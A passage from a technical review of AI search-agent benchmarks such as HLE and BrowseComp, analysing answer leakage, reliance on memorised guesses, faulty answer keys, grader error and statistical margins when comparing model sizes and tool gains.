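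Few reports explain which of these controls they used. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers review 38 documents, including developers' reports, benchmark papers and independent evaluations. In 21 of them, the system could get information from outside its weights, but only one of these fully described its controls against finding answers during the run. The readers often disagreed about which documents this question applied to, so the exact rate is uncertain, but clearly low.

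### Using search to confirm a guess

Even with every leak removed, a model can still rely on recall. It might already favour the right answer to the hummingbird question, search for that number of tendon pairs, and find a page with the same number. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls this "intrinsic knowledge dependence" and tests for it in several ways.

The simplest check is to remove the tools. In one study, six large models each made four attempts at every question on four tests, and a question counted as solved if any attempt was right. On HLE, ByteDance's Seed 2.0 solved 50.2% of the questions without tools. Search added 8.0 points for Seed 2.0, 5.8 for MiniMax M2.5 and 9.0 for Kimi K2.6.

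On BrowseComp, MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with them, a gain of 28.5 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from 20.4% to 69.8%, a gain of 49.4 points. Their scores with tools alone would suggest that the two models search about equally well.

These figures need some care:

- Four attempts reward guessing. On a multiple-choice question with five options, four independent random guesses include the right one 59% of the time. About a quarter of HLE is multiple choice, so guessing alone could be worth up to about 15 points.
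- The researchers switched off V4-Pro's reasoning for the closed-book test, which probably lowered that score and enlarged its tool gain.
- All the models used the same plain harness. In it, Kimi K2.6 averaged 34.7% on HLE with tools, less than the 36.4% that DeepSeek lists for the same model without any. A better harness would probably have produced larger gains from search.

The tool gain already excludes questions that a model reliably answers from memory, but not those on which it is unsure. Suppose a model produces the right answer in one closed-book attempt out of four. If a search result then lets it pick that answer every time, its average score on the question rises from 25% to 100%, although it could already produce the answer without searching. This helps the user, but the model hasn't discovered a missing fact.

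### Taking the evidence away

The second experiment reverses the oracle test, which gives a model the right passages. BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed document collection, labels the documents that support each answer. The researchers deleted those documents and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. The agents could search as usual but could never find support for the correct answer. These are the shares of questions solved within four attempts:

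| Model | Closed-book | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

Every model did much worse with a useless search engine than with none. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses and drop a correct guess when they can't confirm it. Irrelevant passages also made Pandey's small models fail questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

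The instructions may explain part of the drop. The closed-book prompt told the models to make their best educated guess when uncertain, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent following the search prompt should hesitate to give an answer it can't support, and many users would want that. Running both conditions with the same instruction about guessing would show how much of the drop remains.

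The researchers also traced where each search query came from. For every model they examined, more than half the queries relied on information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share rose above 60% later in the search. When a search did return supporting evidence, the models used it within the next three steps only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

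An agent can reasonably base a query on what the model already knows. A chemist who knows that radium decays through lead-210 will look up the half-life of lead-210 without first reading a page that mentions it. The low use of evidence is more worrying, because it means that an agent can find what it needs and still not act on it.

### Questions about recent facts

To prevent agents from answering from memory, the researchers wrote 335 new questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, usually an obscure one about a film, a game, a sports match, a software flaw or an earthquake. Reviewers removed any question that was answerable from earlier sources or that any of three people solved within half an hour.

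All eleven models tested scored below 2% on the new questions without tools. With search, their average scores ranged from 28.0% to 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of 25 to 40 points, but the scores in its main table give a range of 14 to 36. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven but also the smallest drop, and it beat five of the other six open models on the new questions.

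The drop doesn't prove that memory supplied the missing points, because the new questions might be harder. The best evidence that they aren't is that human searchers solved 30% of BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, in similar amounts of time. But questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that whether scores fall on material from after a model's training depends heavily on how the questions are written. Questions generated by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions from the same documents gave very different patterns. The near-zero scores without tools are solid evidence that the models didn't know these facts, but it is less certain how much of the drop with search came from being unable to answer from memory.

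### How the two faults change a comparison of sizes

Leaks help a small model more than a large one. Suppose a share λ of the questions leak, and the agent copies every leaked answer. If it would otherwise have got a share a of those questions right, its total score rises by

λ × (1 − a).

If 3.4% of questions are leaked, a model that would have got 15% of them right gains 2.9 points, while one that would have got 60% right gains 1.4. The gap between the small and large models shrinks by 1.5 points even though the small model reasons no better. Leaks raise scores little when a model can already answer nearly every question. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored only 99% with search, against 97% without.

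Leaks can therefore look like evidence for claim (c), that tools shrink the gap between small and large models. They could instead widen the gap if larger models find leaked copies more often. Han and colleagues' three agents found leaked copies equally often on HLE, but Perplexity doesn't publish the agents' sizes.

Recall favours the large model. It stores more facts, so it can often guess an answer and confirm it with a search or two, where a small model has to find the answer. This may partly explain V4-Pro's lead over V4-Flash on BrowseComp, which suggested that the larger model searches better. For the same reason, a small agent's score with tools is less likely to come from memory, and a small agent that matches a large one on an old test has probably found more of its answers rather than recalled them.

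Knowing less could also make a small agent worse at searching. If more than half of an agent's queries start from its own ideas, poorer ideas lead to poorer queries, as when the 1.7-billion-parameter model wrongly named Sergio Leone as the director of *The Great Silence*. The results for planners of different sizes point the same way. When search finds no support for a guess, a small model might drop it more or less readily than the large models did. Repeating the experiment with deleted documents on small models could settle that, since it has only covered large ones.

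None of these studies tests whether either fault varies with model size. The smallest model of known size in *LiveBrowseComp* has 230 billion parameters, and the open models come from four companies. Among the open models, the smallest scored lowest on the new questions and the largest scored highest, with no clear order in between. The range of their scores narrowed from 16.6 points on BrowseComp to 10.3 on the new questions. This is consistent with some of the differences coming from memory, but lower scores also tend to bunch together.

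A better experiment would run two models of different sizes from the same family on both recent and older questions, with the same harness and search engine, and compare the gap between their scores with tools on each set. Without tools, both models would score near zero on the recent questions, so tools could hardly shrink the gap there. If the gap with tools were smaller on the recent questions than on the older ones, that would suggest the larger model's lead had come partly from stored facts. To test reasoning, the recent questions would also have to require the kind of inference that the radium question does. Questions about obscure facts, such as details of films or software flaws, mostly don't.

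## Checking the answer key, the grader and the margin of error

An agent that copied no leaked answers can still get a misleading score, because some of HLE's official answers are wrong and testers run and grade the exam differently. Many of the reported score differences are also small enough to be due to chance.

### How many official answers are wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, used human reviewers and AI to check HLE's biology and chemistry questions against the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller, vetted set of questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

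In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, HLE's organisers replied that their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions found experts disagreeing with about 18% of the answers. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts have to object. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled a question the others had doubted. Some answers come from contributors' own experiments, which nobody can confirm in the literature. But the organisers acknowledge that the original reviewers did not have to check each solution in full.

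The model filter probably raised the share of questions with wrong answers. If a contributor's answer is wrong, a model that solves the question correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes as too hard for the models. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 attempted submissions had a wrong answer and nearly all of those passed. They would make up about 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that got through, or about 27%, before human reviewers removed any.

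Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted it eight times each as a cross-check, and in-house experts decided whether to accept it. They accepted 668 questions as released. For flawed questions that seemed fixable, two expert teams separately proposed repairs, and the in-house experts chose or combined them to produce 1,143 repaired questions. The other 689 remain uncertain, for example because experts disagreed or checking them requires rarer expertise.

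Many of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written explanation, which graders never use, so not every repair corrected a wrong answer. The repairs seem to have changed the question or answer for about a quarter of the text-only exam, since each model's gain on the whole exam is about a quarter of its gain on those questions. The table gives average accuracy over five attempts for seven of the eight models tested.

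| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
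| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7 to 10 points on the whole exam and 30 to 40 on the changed questions. The models' ranking on the whole exam hardly changed, but the gaps between them did. Gemini's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 15.5 points to 11.8. That 3.7-point change is as large as the 3.6 points that tools added to the gap between DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro, so faults in the answer key can matter as much as the effect in claim (c).

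The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Grok answered 43% of the changed questions correctly but 29% of the whole corrected exam, so the changed questions seem unusually easy for it. We would expect this if wrong answers had let easy questions past the filter. However, models also helped to draft the repairs, which could have made the new answers more like the ones models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but a check by people who hadn't seen any model's answer would be more convincing.

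### What a wrong key does to a tool gain

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for the score that an imperfect checker reports. Let θ be the share of answers that are really right, s the share of right answers that the checker marks right, and α the share of wrong answers that it marks right. The reported score is

r = sθ + α(1 − θ).

The paper applies this to human graders, but it works equally well for a faulty answer key. If s and α are the same with and without tools, subtracting one score from the other gives

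reported gain = (s − α) × true gain.

Suppose 15.4% of the answers in the key are wrong (the organisers' estimate of expert disagreement), the errors are spread evenly, and no wrong answer matches a wrong key. Then s is 0.846 and α is 0, so a true gain of 10 points shows up as 8.5, and the errors can't create a gain where there is none. The gap between large and small models shrinks by the same factor, so the share of it that tools close doesn't change.

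Errors in the answer key can raise or lower the measured benefit of search. One of the questions that Zhai and colleagues repaired describes a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, but the correct answer is the midbrain. An agent that looked this up in a neuroanatomy textbook would find the right answer and be marked wrong. Questions based on a contributor's unpublished results could also penalise search if the published literature points to a different answer.

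Another repaired question shows how search could help an agent match a wrong key. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question asks how often tokens are accepted if the same model does both jobs. The correct rate is 1, but the original key gave a lower one because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in different calculations. An agent that had read engineers' discussions of this rounding might well give the key's answer, while a model working from the formula would not.

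Errors in the answer key also help detect leaks. An agent that matches a wrong official answer has either made the same mistake as the question's contributor, guessed, or seen the key. If turning on search makes an agent match wrong answers much more often, the agent has probably been finding copies of the exam.

Zhai and colleagues report no scores with tools, so we can't tell from their data whether the corrections raise or lower the gain from tools. The closest evidence is Tongyi DeepResearch's gain from search on 149 biology and chemistry questions. Reviewers had already vetted those questions, so that gain doesn't depend on a faulty answer key. A direct test would run one agent with and without tools on both the original and the corrected versions of the changed questions.

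### Graders, question sets and budgets

Models that compare answers with the key also make mistakes. HLE's organisers use o3-mini as the grader, while the independent testing company Artificial Analysis uses its own checking model for its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. If a grader misjudges 2% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, then by the formula above a model that really gets 3% right would score 4.9%, while one that gets 50% right would still score 50%. Such errors therefore inflate the scores of the weakest systems most, including small models without tools.

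If different graders score the answers with tools and the closed-book answers, any difference between the graders looks like part of the tool gain. Using one grader for both conditions removes most of this problem, since the gain then shrinks by only 4%.

Scores also depend on whether the questions with images are included. Zoom's leaderboard lists a few systems on both the full exam and the 2,158 text-only questions. Kimi K2.6 scored 54.0% on the full exam and 55.5% on the text-only part, and the "Heavy" version of xAI's Grok 4 scored 44.4% and 50.7%. These scores imply that Kimi answered about 45% of the 342 questions with images correctly and Grok only about 5%. Comparing a small agent's text-only score with a large model's full-exam score therefore gives the small agent an advantage of one to six points.

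The comparison between ToolOrchestra's manager (37.1%) and GPT-5 (35.1%) does not have this fault, because Su and colleagues ran both systems themselves on the text-only questions. OpenAI's own figure of 35.2% for GPT-5 with tools is for the full exam.

That near-match is a little suspicious because text-only scores are usually higher, so GPT-5 may have done slightly worse in Su and colleagues' harness than in OpenAI's. They also report that they couldn't reproduce OpenAI's 84.2% on τ²-Bench, a test of calling functions, and measured 77.7% instead. If GPT-5 would have scored two points higher on the text-only questions in OpenAI's harness, the manager's lead over it disappears.

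Evaluations also differ in how many turns and how much reasoning they allow. All the systems that Su and colleagues tested at several turn limits scored higher on HLE when they could take more turns, from 10 up to 100. Artificial Analysis lists each effort setting separately, and Claude Opus 5 scored 54.9% at the maximum setting and 54.4% at the one below. Effort mattered far more for the preview of V4-Flash. HLE's organisers compared six reasoning models and found that accuracy rose with response length up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell, perhaps because models write most on questions they can't solve.

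The number of attempts can make a larger difference than any of these. Zoom lists Kimi K2 Thinking at 44.9% in its standard mode and 51.0% in its heavy mode. Artificial Analysis allows one attempt per question. Its scores can fairly be compared with an average over several complete runs, such as the five that Zhai and colleagues used.

### How large a difference could be luck

An exam is a sample of the questions that experts could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a system answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

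SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

About 95% of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of what the system would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions.

| Questions | Score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 (full HLE) | 35% | 1.0 | ± 1.9 |
| 2,158 (text-only) | 35% | 1.0 | ± 2.0 |
| 668 (accepted as released) | 35% | 1.8 | ± 3.6 |
| 149 (vetted biology and chemistry) | 25% | 3.5 | ± 7.0 |
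| 200 (random sample) | 4% | 1.4 | ± 2.7 |

HLE's organisers publish scores with margins of error, such as 25.3 ± 1.7 for GPT-5 without tools. On Scale AI's leaderboard *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (April 2025), seven models with scores from 6.58% to 8.61% share fourth place.

If two scores have independent errors, their difference is less certain than either score. Its standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), or about 1.4 times that of one score when the two standard errors are similar. Claim (c), that tools shrink the size gap, depends on the change in the gap, which involves four scores and so has about twice the standard error of one.

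For DeepSeek's summer releases, each score has a standard error of about 1 point, so the standard error of the change in the gap is about 2 points. Tools widened the gap by 3.6 points, or 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual significance threshold of 1.96. For the preview versions, the changes were under one point, too small to distinguish from zero. These results can't establish that tools widen the gap, but they make a substantial narrowing very unlikely for the summer releases. The experiment by Żywot and colleagues on 200 HLE questions is much less informative, because the gap between the two Qwen3 models grew by 2.5 points with a standard error of about the same size.

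### Comparing systems question by question

These calculations treat the scores as if they came from separate exams. Two systems that take the same exam usually agree on most questions, so a paired test, which looks only at the questions where they differ, is more sensitive. Let b be the number of questions that only the first system answered correctly and c the number that only the second did. The difference in scores is (b − c)/n, and it passes the usual 5% threshold when

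|b − c| > 1.96 × √(b + c).

When the numbers are very small, it is better to count the questions that only one of the two systems got right. If the systems are equally good, each of these is like a coin toss. In the study by Żywot and colleagues, a single 8-billion-parameter model with tools scored 3.0% on HLE and a team of four copies scored 4.0%, which is six correct answers against eight. The strongest evidence for the team would be if it got the same six right and two more. But two coin tosses come out the same way half the time, so no pattern of answers behind these scores could show that the team is better.

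If all the disagreements go the same way, there must be at least six to bring the probability of that happening by luck below 5%. Even the 32-billion-parameter model's lead over the team, 13 correct answers against 8, falls short of that threshold. If every disagreement went its way, there would be five, and five disagreements all go the same way by luck about 6% of the time.

The paired test can also strengthen a result. Search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's score on the 149 biology and chemistry questions by 9.4 points. If the scores with and without search came from two separate exams, the gain would have a standard error of 4.6 points and barely pass the threshold. But both scores come from the same questions, so the paired test would confirm the gain unless search made the agent miss well over half of the 23 questions it got right without it, which is unlikely for an agent trained to search.

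ToolOrchestra's lead of 2 points is about 43 questions. It passes the threshold only if the manager and GPT-5 disagreed on fewer than about 480 of the 2,158 questions, or 22%. That may well be the case, since the manager often passes questions to GPT-5, but we can't tell from the two total scores.

A reader can't run a paired test without results for each question. The Stanford AIMS Lab has collected such results for 19 models on 1,792 HLE questions, but they cover only 39% of the model-question pairs. If the gaps are random, any two models share about 270 questions. Developers could solve this for their own agents by publishing which questions each agent answered correctly with and without tools.

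### Which subjects the gain came from

The total tool gain is an average over subjects, weighted by each subject's share of the exam. If subject k makes up a share w of the questions and tools add g points on it, then

G = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … 

Mathematics is 41% of HLE, and the other subjects range from 4% for engineering to 11% for biology and medicine. Consider two invented agents that both gain 10 points on HLE:

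| | Gain in mathematics | Gain in other subjects | On HLE (41% mathematics) | On an exam with 20% mathematics | On an exam with 60% mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0 | 17 | 10 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Agent B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Agent A probably benefits from looking up facts, and its gain would double between the last two exams even though the agent hasn't changed. Agent B's gain is better evidence for claim (d), that the improvement comes from better inference, though part of that gain could come from running calculations in code or finding a published theorem.

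Published figures rarely allow this kind of analysis. Phan and colleagues break HLE scores down by subject, but only for models without tools. Even there, the mix of subjects affects the comparison, since o3-mini's lead over o1 came mainly from mathematics and physics. The 9.4 points that search added for Tongyi DeepResearch were measured on two subjects, and there is no matching figure for mathematics.

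Errors in the answer key also distort this comparison. Zhai and colleagues found the largest improvements after correction in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller ones in chemistry and computer science. Biology and medicine depend heavily on facts, so a search agent's true gain there may be larger than its score on the original exam suggests.

A newer version of the exam would make it easier to separate gains on reasoning from gains on knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half knowledge. A developer could report the gain from tools on each half. With 500 questions per half, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ±4.4 points, so without question-by-question results, only a fairly large difference between the two gains would be convincing.
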